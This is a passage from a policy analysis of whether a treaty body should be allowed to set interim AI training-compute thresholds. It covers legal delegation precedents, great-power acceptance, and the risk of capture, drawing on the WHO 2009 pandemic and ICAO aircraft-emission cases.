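Separating political decisions from technical ones would still leave the body some judgment. If the evidence suggests that the gain from a new method is between 2 and 5 times, a committee that assumes 5 accepts more stopped projects in exchange for more safety, while one that assumes 2 accepts less safety in exchange for fewer stopped projects. The treaty could settle this in advance by telling the body to use its central estimate or the cautious end of the range, so that governments make this political choice.

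### States without a large AI company

Weaker states also complain that they would have little say in an expert body. Most people who understand frontier training live in a few countries and have worked for a few companies. A committee chosen for expertise would therefore probably include several Americans and very few Africans, while one chosen for geographical balance might have trouble understanding the evidence.

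The complaint about influence is weaker for a ban, because a lower limit mainly burdens countries where developers train large models. A country where nobody trains above 10^24 FLOP loses nothing today if experts lower the limit from 10^25 to 3.3×10^24, and it gains whatever protection the limit gives. Many such governments would presumably welcome quick restraints on the United States and China.

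In the long run, the power would be less attractive to countries that trail in AI. An order lowering the threshold has to exempt finished models to be workable, so each cut lets the leading countries keep what they have already trained while making it harder for others to catch up. India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because it similarly divides the world into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. If technical staff could widen such a gap between meetings of the treaty's parties, a country in India's position would have one more reason not to join.

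The ozone treaty's double majority is a partial answer, since neither rich nor poor countries can pass an adjustment that most of the other group opposes. A compute treaty could require the same majorities to confirm an interim value. Smaller states may not get even this protection. When governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, smaller states worried about giving the Security Council lawmaking power, but Helfer notes that they won only minor concessions because the benefits of membership were too large to refuse.

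### Why an American court would probably not enforce the number

A US court has already decided a case about numbers that treaty parties set without a new ratification. In NRDC v. EPA, decided in August 2006, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency over methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

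The parties had decided in 1997 that even critical users should get newly made methyl bromide only if existing stocks could not supply them. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, of which 7,659 tonnes could be new. The agency wrote these figures into a rule. The environmental group argued that American stocks were large, so the parties' decisions required the agency to allow less new production.

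The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce, so it never decided whether the group was right about the stocks. The Clean Air Act required the agency to act consistently with the Protocol, but the judges took this to mean the treaty the Senate had approved, without later decisions made under it. They regarded those decisions as political commitments between governments, and a government that thought the United States had broken one could raise it in negotiations.

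The judges chose this reading because the alternative raised a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, either Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, or it had allowed a treaty to be amended without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. The court called the question serious but interpreted the statute so that it didn't have to decide whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional.

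A technical body would start from a worse position than the parties to the ozone treaty. The United States was one of those parties, took part in their decisions and could have resisted them. Experts serving in a personal capacity, or a director-general who takes no instructions, would set a threshold for American companies without a vote by any American official. A court that would not enforce decisions the American government had agreed to would be unlikely to enforce that threshold.

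The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Medellín v. Texas in 2008. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not enforceable domestic law and that the president could not make it so on his own. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. A president who wanted to obey an interim compute threshold would likewise need a statute.

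If Congress passed a law giving interim values legal force, the law would have a reasonable chance in court. The Supreme Court has hardly used the rule against delegating legislative power since the 1930s, and in 2025 it upheld a somewhat similar arrangement. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies for a fund that subsidises service in poor and remote areas. A private company projects the fund's costs, and the resulting charge counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The court accepted this because the commission kept the final say. On that reasoning, Congress could probably let an outside body propose a threshold that takes effect quickly, as long as an American official can stop it.

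### What the EU's top court allows

Europe's court was at first similarly suspicious of delegation. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, delegated the running of a scrap metal scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. These bodies calculated what each steel company had to pay to keep imported scrap affordable. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the Community's Court of Justice annulled the decision requiring it to pay.

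The court objected that the two bodies were not bound by duties that applied to the High Authority, such as giving reasons and publishing data, and that companies could not challenge their decisions in court as they could the High Authority's. It also held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. An institution may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy, because the delegate would then be making the choices and nobody could hold the institution responsible for them.

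Britain relied on Meroni when it asked the court to strike down ESMA's emergency power over short selling. The court dismissed the challenge in January 2014 (case C-270/12), and ESMA used the power in 2020 to halve the reporting threshold. A treaty could copy most of the features that led the court to uphold the power.

| What the court relied on | How an interim compute threshold compares |
|---|---|
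| EU legislators had created ESMA, and judges can review its acts | A treaty would create the body, but no court could review it unless the treaty provided one |
| ESMA may act only on a cross-border threat that national regulators have not dealt with adequately | A bare "security risk" is much looser; a measured gain in training efficiency would be about as tight |
| ESMA must weigh whether the measure addresses the threat and whether its costs are disproportionate | Neither published draft requires this |
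| ESMA can choose only from a short list of measures | The body could change one number, ideally within a cap |
| ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board and notify national regulators | A treaty could require consultation, at the cost of a few days |
| Measures last three months unless ESMA renews them | Similar, with renewal preferably left to governments |

The court also accepted that legislators may give such a power to a specialised agency where the subject needs technical expertise, even though the EU's founding treaties mention delegation only to the Commission and, for carrying out laws, to the Council.

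The power the court upheld allows ESMA to ban short sales outright, so European law doesn't reserve bans for politicians. ESMA has since used a parallel power over financial products. From July 2018 it banned the sale to ordinary investors of binary options, which are bets on whether a price will rise or fall. From August it also capped the leverage these investors could use to bet on prices through another product, at ratios from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. Each measure lasted three months, and ESMA renewed it until national regulators had rules of their own. A regulator had set provisional numbers restricting what companies could sell, and no parliament had voted on them. The measures hurt some brokers badly, but no government saw them as a threat to national power.

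ESMA is an EU agency, whereas a treaty body would be outside the EU. The court considered such a body in 1977, when the EU's predecessor planned a fund with Switzerland to take surplus barges out of service on the Rhine. The court objected to other parts of the agreement but saw no improper delegation, because the text defined the fund's powers so precisely that they were merely executive. A capped clause limited to measuring training efficiency might pass the same test, but an open power to respond to security risks might well fail it.

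EU courts are also more willing than American ones to apply the decisions of treaty bodies. In the Sevince case of 1990, the Court of Justice held that a Turkish worker could rely directly on decisions of a council that the EU's predecessor and Turkey had set up to run their association agreement, because those decisions were clear and precise enough for a judge to apply. However, that council consisted of representatives of the two sides, who had to agree on its decisions.

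### Adopting the number at home

Because of these limits, the treaty usually obliges the state to apply the body's number, and a domestic law or regulator then imposes it on companies. This mostly avoids the constitutional problem, because no outside body makes domestic law. But the domestic step brings back the delay that the interim power was meant to remove.

The second step can take months, as it did for methyl bromide. The ozone parties set the American figures in March 2004, and the Environmental Protection Agency published its rule nine months later, in late December. If a technical body signed a 180-day order on 1 March and the regulator took as long, the domestic rule would be published around 1 December, three months after the order expired. A thirty-day order would expire before most regulators had published a draft. In the meantime, the state would be in breach of the treaty,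 although its companies would be acting lawfully.

Legislators can shorten the delay by preparing the law in advance, and they have done so in several ways.

- A statute can copy the treaty's number as it stands on a certain day. In 1998 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to follow the Protocol's schedule for methyl bromide as in effect on 21 October of that year. This is the safest form constitutionally, and useless for a number that changes.
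- It can order a regulator to follow changes. Another section of the Clean Air Act requires the agency to speed up a phase-out if the parties to the Protocol do, but only after it has asked the public for comments.
- It can also let the regulator skip its normal procedure. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, if the drug treaties then in force require control of a drug, the attorney general must order it without the usual findings and hearings.

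The drug law is the best model for compute because an official in Washington signs the order and is accountable for it, but has little to decide. British public health law offers another model. It lets ministers make urgent rules that take effect immediately and lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. The government used this procedure for the 2020 lockdown. An interim threshold could enter British law the same way, and the 28-day limit is close to the thirty days in MIRI's draft.

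A licence might be faster still. MIRI's draft already requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. National regulators could make it a condition of every approval that the company obeys any lower limit the technical body sets, so a new limit would bind the company the day it was issued. American companies might argue in court that a condition that changes on a foreign official's word effectively delegates power to that official. To reduce that risk, the regulator could keep the right to suspend the condition within 14 days, as the FCC can with its charges. This would give the country a veto under domestic law even if the treaty has none.

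A state has to build all of this before it receives its first order. A treaty could help by making an approved domestic procedure a condition of membership, so a country that still needed nine months to act could not count as a full party.

### Would the United States or China accept it?

Legal technique matters little if the United States and China, the two countries with the largest training runs, refuse the power. Recent events suggest they would. Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI when he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, and China wants any global governance to run through the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council.

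Great powers have long resisted this kind of authority. In March 1989, 24 governments declared at The Hague that protecting the atmosphere required a new authority that could make decisions even without unanimous agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not sign. The climate convention that governments adopted three years later created no such authority.

When great powers accept rules that bind without each state's consent, they have usually kept a veto. Helfer's examples show this pattern, although he uses them for a different purpose. Amendments to the International Monetary Fund's charter can bind dissenting members if three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, approve. The United States alone holds more than 15%, enough to block an amendment. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council imposed rules against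 terrorist financing on all 191 UN members. The core of those rules came from a convention that only four states had ratified, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed them.

The director-general of the World Health Organization has the closest existing power of any international official. Under rules from 2005, the director-general can declare an international health emergency and issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless extended. These recommendations work almost exactly like an interim value, except that they aren't binding. The United States nevertheless rejected amendments to the rules in July 2025, citing sovereignty.

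Both governments also keep ways to avoid obligations under treaties they have joined. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 prohibits applying treaties in ways that harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. In 2016 China rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea, although the convention that governed the tribunal makes such rulings binding.

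MIRI argues that the power is tolerable because each interim threshold would be short-lived and subject to veto. Neither government would have to accept a threshold it disliked for more than thirty days or, on some readings of the draft, more than a few hours. The obvious objection is that the power is hardly binding if the states it is meant to bind can cancel it.

How much power the experts keep when governments can object depends on whether those governments are opposed or only slow to decide. Suppose Washington needs 20 days to study a proposed cut and Beijing needs 40, and both end up agreeing. If the cut required approval from both, it would take effect on day 40. If it applied until a government objected, it would take effect immediately, 40 days sooner. Under MIRI's thirty-day rule, it would lapse on day 30 and return on day 40, which is a good argument for a somewhat longer period.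 If Beijing opposed the cut from the start, it would object on the first day and the experts would gain almost nothing.

If governments have a veto, the technical body cannot overrule them, but it can still act before a government has made up its mind. That power is worth having because slowness is probably at least as common as opposition. The European Commission, for example, has taken more than a year over its own threshold without anyone openly blocking a change. A government that objects also has to do so against a published finding, which is some deterrent, though it would not stop a determined government.

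A government that would have vetoed an order on the first day might ignore it if the veto applied only at the end of the thirty days, so the later veto may be stronger only on paper. Helfer thinks noncompliance is the most common response to an unwanted rule, because renegotiating takes too long and leaving the treaty is too damaging. He cites Scott Barrett's account of former Soviet states that could not meet the ozone limits in the early 1990s. They would have been worse off outside the treaty, and the penalty for breaking it was unspecified, so they were tempted to break it. An early veto lets a government object within the rules.

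### When obeying is in a state's own interest

Helfer contributes to this dispute mainly by asking whether a state would want to obey the new rule anyway, which he examines with simple games. Suppose two states each decide whether to obey a lower threshold, and each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | The other state obeys | The other state trains anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology dominates: obey | 4 | 1 |
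| Fear of the technology dominates: train anyway | 3 | 2 |
| Desire for a lead dominates: obey | 3 | 1 |
| Desire for a lead dominates: train anyway | 4 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other state obeys, a state that mostly fears the technology expects 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from obeying and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from training. It does better by obeying when p is above one half. This is a Stag Hunt, and Helfer thinks the fight against terrorism includes games of this type. A state that mostly wants the lead expects 1 + 2p from obeying and 2 + 2p from training, so it does one point better by training whatever the other state does. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, which Helfer sees in global environmental protection.

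In a Stag Hunt, each state wants to comply if it trusts the other to do so. An expert body could therefore do a lot of good even without enforcement power, because a single public threshold, backed by inspections, raises that trust. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each state prefers to break the treaty whatever the other does, so the threshold changes nothing unless the treaty attaches penalties or benefits large enough to make compliance the better choice.

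Which game the United States and China are playing depends on what their leaders believe, and at present they seem closer to the second. A technical finding might change those beliefs. Evidence that a new method brings a dangerous capability within easy reach could increase fear of the capability, but it would also show both governments that the method works and is worth having. Experts cannot control whether a president reacts to their report with fear or with a desire for the method.

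Helfer also warns about a drawback that arises before anyone signs, and that defenders of the power rarely consider. If states expect a body to create obligations without their consent, some will stay out unless the drafters offer concessions, such as weaker inspections or a looser initial limit. A treaty with an interim power and a ban at 10^25 could therefore protect less than one with no such power but a ban at 3×10^24, at least for the first year or so.

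### Reporting duties and bans

The case for the power is sound when a threshold only triggers reports. Advance consent is enough, because the most a state can lose is small and easy to describe. EU judges have upheld a close equivalent. Delays in domestic law also matter less, since a report that arrives two months late still gives the body most of the information it needed. The remaining worry is secrecy, because neither the United States nor China would want a rival's citizen reading its companies' training plans. One solution, based on ESMA's short-selling rule, is for companies to report to their own regulator, which would pass on only totals or summaries.

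The objections to letting the technical body impose an interim ban alone are mostly persuasive. The stakes can grow long after ratification, stopping a training run may set a company back by months it can't recover, and American courts would probably not enforce the threshold without a statute. The two governments that matter most would almost certainly insist on a veto. An interim ban could still cover the weeks governments need to decide if it came with an early veto, a cap and domestic laws prepared in advance. It would have no practical effect if it overrode a great power's open refusal.

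The duty to get approval before a large run falls between the two. An interim order could immediately lower the threshold for approval and leave the threshold for the ban where the parties had set it. The company with a run at 6×10^24 FLOP would then have to ask its own government for permission to continue, with the technical body's finding attached to the request. Officials who answer to that country's leaders would decide, which removes most of the constitutional problem and much of the great powers' objection. But a government could approve its own company's run every time, so the order would work only if the other parties could see the approvals.

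## Capture of the body, and how it could be held to account

A body that sets interim values would be worth influencing, because a single value could stop a competitor's training run. Capture, the steering of a public body's decisions by those it regulates or by one member state, can happen without bribery. An expert who has seen only a company's own figures, and who may want to work there again, can reach the company's preferred answer in good faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, and a compute body would face all of them: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

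### Routes to capture

The body would depend on developers for data. Suppose it sets an interim value by dividing the parties' number, 10^25 FLOP, by the measured gain from a new method. If the gain is 2, the limit becomes 5×10^24, and if it is 3, the limit becomes 3.3×10^24. A company planning a run of 4.5×10^24 FLOP would be under the limit only in the first case. Because gains can vary with the size of the experiment, the company could favor that result by choosing which experiments to send, without falsifying anything. The campaign group Transport & Environment says that while ICAO developed its first carbon dioxide limit for aircraft, industry similarly controlled all the data and added one conservative assumption after another.

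The body could protect itself from capture by owning chips. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could repeat an experiment of 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and one of 3×10^23 FLOP in three and a half days. But the body would have to hire people able to run these experiments, and most of them have worked for the companies concerned.

Someone on a public salary may expect to earn several times as much at a developer later, which gives them a reason not to offend developers now. A former employee of a developer may still own shares in it. A committee with nobody from industry might not understand the evidence, but one full of industry experts would in effect let companies vote on their own limit.

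Governments can also bring in company interests by nominating people who work for a company. Money is another means of influence. By 2020, obligatory contributions covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors decided what much of the rest was for. A compute body short of money might accept free computing time from a developer, which would look generous and be hard to give up.

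### Which way a captured body would move the number

The direction depends on who has done the capturing.

| Who | Number they would probably want for a ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company whose finished models exceed the new limit | Lower | It keeps its models and rivals cannot match them |
| A leading company with a larger run planned | Higher | The run can go ahead |
| A developer with an unusually efficient secret method | Lower | Rivals need more computation for the same result |
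| A state whose largest planned run is 5×10^24 FLOP | Just above 5×10^24 | Its own project continues and larger foreign ones stop |
| Chip makers | Higher | Larger runs need more chips |
| Professions that AI threatens | Lower | Slower progress protects their work |

The last row follows *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that a central AI regulator might serve groups other than AI companies. Its examples of groups with something to lose include lawyers, teachers and the media. A company might also lobby for a higher limit until its largest run finishes, then for a lower one.

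Outsiders can't recognise capture from the threshold value alone. France and Germany wanted the EU's threshold changed to help their companies, and safety researchers wanted it changed for different reasons. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out that a rule can match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator. Investigators have to look at how the body reached its decision, as they did with influenza and aviation.

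### The 2009 influenza pandemic

WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, on the advice of an emergency committee of 16 experts. The declaration activated contracts under which governments had promised to buy vaccines. The pandemic was much milder than governments had feared, and they ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unused antiviral drugs.

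A year later Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, investigated WHO's advisers for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They compared WHO documents with drug companies' marketing material, the experts' own declarations in journals, and papers released under freedom of information laws. The expert who wrote the antivirals annex to WHO's 2004 guidance had been paid by Roche, which made one of the two main drugs, for lectures and consultancy. The guidance told countries considering these drugs to stockpile them. The experts who wrote two other annexes had also declared payments from drug companies in journals, but WHO published none of these interests with the guidance. When the journalists asked for the declarations, the director-general's office refused to release them.

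WHO also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret, apart from the chair's, saying it wanted to protect members from outside influence. Because of the secrecy, journalists blamed the members of a separate vaccine committee, whose names were public, for decisions they had not made.

This was strong evidence of ties and of poor disclosure, but Cohen and Carter did not show that any expert had changed advice to suit a company, and much of what they found concerned planning years before the declaration. In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Chan said that commercial interests had never entered her decisions, "not for one second". She argued that the criteria for a pandemic were clearly defined and hard to bend, and that WHO had finished the plan containing them in February 2009, before the new virus appeared. CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules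 need tightening* (2010) reports that WHO expressed regret for leaving the advisers' industry connections out of the 2004 guidance.

WHO named the members of its H1N1 committee in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over, and disclosed that several had industry interests. One member, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, told Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* that these were not relevant, because the committee had never advised on drugs or vaccines. But a committee that advises only on whether a pandemic has begun can still make a vaccine company a lot of money if its advice activates vaccine contracts. A compute body that measured only training efficiency would have the same problem, since its findings would determine which companies could continue.

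An outside committee then spent a year reviewing WHO's response. It read WHO's internal documents and heard from drug companies as well as critics, including the BMJ's editor. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found "no evidence of malfeasance". But it criticised WHO for managing conflicts of interest poorly, and concluded that keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret had fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide. WHO had also edited its online descriptions of a pandemic without explanation, so an attempted correction looked like a change to the definition.

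I would trust the main finding, with the reservation that the reviewers could read WHO's files but presumably not the drug companies'. Their independence was also in doubt at first. According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of the review's original 29 members came from the same roster of experts as the emergency committee, and one was the emergency committee's chair. He resigned from the review before it finished and gave evidence to it instead.

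### Industry in ICAO's environmental committee

*Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025), a report by the think tank InfluenceMap, counted the delegates at the February 2025 meeting of the ICAO committee that drafts limits on aircraft noise and emissions. Industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 14 to 1, up from 10 to 1 in 2022 and 7 to 1 in 2019. Corporate representatives made up 34% of all delegates, and environmental groups perhaps 2 or 3%. Eight people representing governments were employees of aviation or fossil fuel companies. The official list did not give company affiliations, and the researchers used LinkedIn to identify some industry employees in the committee's working groups.

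Attendance is a weak measure of influence. There were so few environmental delegates that one or two more can change the ratio a lot. Most delegates were not from industry, and ICAO (2025) says that only 33 member states, not observers such as the industry associations, take part in final decisions. However, InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2022) points out that the committee admitted seven industry groups and only one environmental group.

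The strongest evidence of capture concerns how a government's position was formed, rather than the meeting itself. Transport & Environment's *Emails show Airbus writes aircraft CO2 rules* describes messages between Airbus and the European Commission from before the February 2016 committee meeting that agreed the first carbon dioxide limit for aircraft. The Commission sent Airbus the draft European position and asked what it could accept. When officials sent the proposed limits on 4 December 2015, Airbus replied within three minutes: "Yes, we can live with this." The committee excluded all observers when it made the final decision, but EU countries held eight of its 24 seats, so Airbus could influence the decision through the European position without attending.

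The group had campaigned for a stricter limit, and some of the emails are partly redacted. They do not show what Europe would have proposed without Airbus, which probably knew better than anyone what its aircraft could achieve. But consulting a manufacturer about technical limits is different from letting it make final changes to a negotiating paper. Transport & Environment also found no sign that the Commission had consulted other groups in the same way.

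At the 2025 meeting, industry had its largest recorded advantage in numbers, yet the committee recommended the stricter carbon dioxide limit for new designs that the Council later adopted. Its limit for aircraft already in production was much more lenient, and ICAO (2025) describes it as a way "to prevent backsliding". A committee can tighten a standard and still leave current products almost untouched. The equivalent in a compute treaty would be a ban whose threshold was always set slightly above the largest planned training run.

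### Evidence from AI policy

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else. The researchers examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited and checked its output against documents they had annotated by hand. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

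The study measures what people submitted, not how officials used it. It covers only consultations that led to a government response and excludes private meetings and confidential submissions. A compute body would get its most important evidence confidentially, as training code and records that nobody else has. Public comments may be where companies need influence least. Tran and colleagues also review earlier work suggesting that AI companies shape evidence before it reaches any regulator, by funding academic research and controlling the data and chips that researchers need.

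### The rules for the EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's panel of 60 AI experts is the best current model for independence rules, although it can only advise. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or a close family member's, that could reasonably seem to compromise them, and update the declaration when circumstances change. The Commission publishes their names, CVs and declarations. It can dismiss a member who breaks the rules and appoint a replacement from a reserve list.

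These rules would have prevented much of the trouble over the 2004 influenza guidance, because its main author was working for a drug company at the time. The rules have three gaps that a treaty should close.

The ban on working for a provider covers only the two-year term. A member could accept a job with a developer the day after leaving, and having worked for one before does not disqualify anyone. Past employment is a poor sign of loyalty. Two panel members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI and have criticised it in public. The prospect of a future job seems a greater risk, and a treaty could require members to wait a year before joining a developer. It would probably have to provide pay for that year, or few people would apply.

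Second, all the terms began in June 2026 and will end in 2028, so the Commission could replace the whole panel at once if it disliked the advice. Staggering the terms, with a third of the seats changing every two years, would prevent this.

The third and more serious gap is that the panel depends on the Commission for almost everything. Commission departments run its secretariat, which also checks for conflicts of interest. A request for a developer's data needs the support of a third of the members (20 people), and the AI Office can refuse it. A formal alert needs a majority of at least 31, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. This arrangement is reasonable for advisers, but in a treaty body it would let whoever ran the secretariat stop an order by withholding the evidence.

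### What the usual safeguards would have changed

Proposals for expert bodies tend to recommend the same few protections, several of which would have made little difference in the influenza and aviation cases.

| Safeguard | Influenza, 2004–2010 | Aircraft limit, 2016 | Interim compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons and data | Less suspicion, probably the same declaration | The EU's position leaked before the meeting, with no visible effect | Others can check the measured gain |
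| Disclosure of interests | Governments could have sought other advice before stockpiling | Little effect, since Airbus worked through officials | Shows ties to developers |
| Staggered terms | Little effect | Little effect | No one can replace the committee at once |
| Second expert panel | Useful for the drug guidance | Independent experts had already reported | Catches errors, if somebody must respond to it |
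| Quorum across regions | Little effect | Little effect, since Europe had a third of the seats | One country's experts cannot decide alone |
| Assessed (obligatory) funding | Little effect, since companies paid advisers rather than WHO | Little effect | Less pressure from large donors |

A second panel helps only if the decision-maker has to respond to it. In 1999 the US drug regulator's advisory committee voted 13 to 4 against approving the influenza drug zanamivir, and managers approved it anyway, according to a former official who spoke to Cohen and Carter. Independent experts consulted by ICAO advised that regulation could speed up cuts in aircraft emissions, but ICAO's committee still chose a limit that, according to Transport & Environment, required no better technology than aircraft already used. A treaty could say that if the second panel rejected a finding, the interim value would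 lapse after 30 days instead of 180.

A regional quorum has to apply to votes as well as attendance. A committee of 20 that needs 14 votes could also require them to come from at least four of the five UN regional groups, with no more than three members from any one country. Members should be able to vote remotely, so that a region cannot block an order by staying away.

Mandatory funding protects a body from donors who attach conditions, but not from a large member that threatens to stop paying. Contributions were mandatory under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet the United States still got José Bustani removed as director-general.

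Publicity may work only if it comes early. In January 2016 the European Parliament accidentally published a briefing with the EU's position on aircraft, and The Guardian reported it on 22 January, more than two weeks before the committee agreed the limit. Governments did not change course. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) contrasts ICAO with the International Maritime Organization (IMO), where delegates sign no confidentiality agreements and authors can publish their submissions. The IMO has gone further than ICAO on climate policy, but its openness did not protect it from a powerful member. In October 2025 its members postponed by a year a plan to charge ships for emissions, after the United States had threatened countries that supported it.

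### Challenging a number

Both governments and affected companies should be able to challenge the body's decisions. If only governments could, a company would have to persuade its own government to act for it, and a small state might not want the dispute. Companies also have the most to lose and the best evidence. Governments should be able to challenge a refusal to act as well, because otherwise the procedure would protect only those who want a higher limit. The body could be required to answer such a challenge with written reasons within 14 days.

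National courts are poorly suited to hearing challenges to the body's decisions, since international organisations usually have immunity there and courts in different countries might disagree. The International Court of Justice can act quickly when it has to. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine applied, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. But only states can bring cases, and final judgments take years. A standing treaty panel of one judge and two technical experts would be quicker.

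The treaty also has to say whether the number stays in force during the challenge. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends most of the ICAO Council's decisions on disputes between states. When four Arab states appealed against a Council decision about their closure of airspace to Qatar, the International Court of Justice took two years to rule, and it ruled only on whether the Council could hear the case. An interim compute value suspended for that long would be worthless. Companies can appeal decisions by the EU's financial regulators to a joint board, but those decisions stay in force unless the board suspends them.

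The EU's rule suits an interim ban better. In the example from the clause, a company with a thousand chips has five weeks of training left when the order arrives. If a challenge suspended the order, the company would file one that morning and finish the model before anybody heard the case. If the order stays in force, a mistaken order can cost the company money. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, a thousand idle chips cost about $1 million over 14 days and $6.5 million over 90. The company could put the chips to other work, but a developer with a hundred thousand chips and a product to launch would lose far more.

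The panel should have 14 days to decide whether to suspend the order for the company that complained, and perhaps 60 for a full ruling. It should check whether the body followed the procedure, stayed within the cap and had evidence for the gain it claimed. It should not choose a different threshold, because that would only shift the power to set thresholds to three people who weren't chosen for that role. A small fund could compensate companies if the panel annulled an order. Compensation would also make the body more careful, though paying it from the body's own budget might make the body timid.

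### Recall and reporting

Governments need a way to remove a director-general who abuses the power, but they can use the same procedure to punish one who uses it properly. In April 2002 they voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove Bustani. He challenged his dismissal at the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but the ruling came too late to protect his independence, and he did not return to the post.

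A treaty could limit recall of the director-general to listed grounds, such as hiding an interest or exceeding the cap, and require a hearing and a two-thirds vote of all members. Disagreement with a threshold would not be a ground. The order setting the threshold should stay in force after a recall until it expires or governments end it, because otherwise members could cancel a threshold by removing the director-general. A single, longer term would also help, since a director-general who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone.

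Regular reports would help governments judge the body's work before resorting to recall. Within 14 days of each order, the body could send all parties its evidence, its calculation, the votes, any dissenting opinions and a list of its contacts with companies and governments. Without that list, outsiders might learn of the contacts too late to act, as happened when Transport & Environment had to pursue an appeal for 18 months to get the Airbus emails.

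The timing of the body's reports also matters. According to InfluenceMap, ICAO published the report of its February 2025 environmental meeting seven months later, 11 days before the Assembly that was to discuss the subject. A compute treaty could require the body to publish its annual report 60 days before the conference.

### Was the number right?

Governments should also check later whether the body's findings were correct. This is easier if the body makes a specific claim, such as the one in the example, that the new method achieves with 3.3×10^24 FLOP what used to take 10^25. Developers may lawfully use the new method to train models just below the new limit, and the body can compare these with older models trained with 10^25 FLOP. It could not test in the same way whether the models it prevented would have been dangerous, because nobody would have trained them.

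In each order, the body could estimate the gain as a range, set so that it expects the true figure to fall inside nine times out of ten. Reviewers could then count how often it did. At two orders a year, they would have ten ranges to check after five years, and a body whose ranges were right only 70% of the time would still have a 38% chance of getting at least eight of the ten right. Reviewers would therefore spot gross errors quickly but need decades to detect modest overconfidence.

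The conference should choose the reviewers, and none of them should have worked on the orders. At WHO, the director-general proposed the review of her own response, and the review's report came almost two years after the declaration. A review of a compute order would have to finish before the next conference to affect the decision on that order, but a slower, deeper review every few years would still be useful.

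### Secret evidence

A compute body would often have good reasons to keep its evidence secret, because it could be a government's intelligence about a foreign project, a company's trade secrets or a description of a method that others could copy. But secrecy can also hide capture, and WHO's experience suggests that people will suspect capture whenever they can't check for it.

The first step is to keep as little secret as possible. Experts' names rarely need to be secret. David Salisbury, who chaired WHO's vaccine committee, told Cohen and Carter that secrecy was justified if disclosure put people at risk, as in discussions of bioterrorism, but not for influenza. Experts who decide on a ban might face pressure from governments and companies, so the treaty could publish the full list of members, choose by lot who examines each case, and name them when the order ends. Transport & Environment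 argued in *ICAO decides CO2 standard* that a body can protect companies' data without closing the whole discussion, because much of it is political.

For the rest, several existing arrangements let outsiders check evidence they may not publish.

- A few people can read it under strict conditions. In the EU's panel, only the member leading a task and two colleagues may see a developer's data, for a limited time. WHO's reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal documents.
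- British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for a person who can't.
- The body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence file on the day of the order. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so when the body released the evidence a year later, everyone could confirm that it was the original.

Intelligence from governments is the hardest kind of evidence for the body to handle. A state could tell the body that a rival's company had found a dangerous new method and ask for a limit that would stop that company. In February 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that proved largely wrong. The body should not issue an order based on evidence that it can't check and that its reviewers aren't allowed to see.

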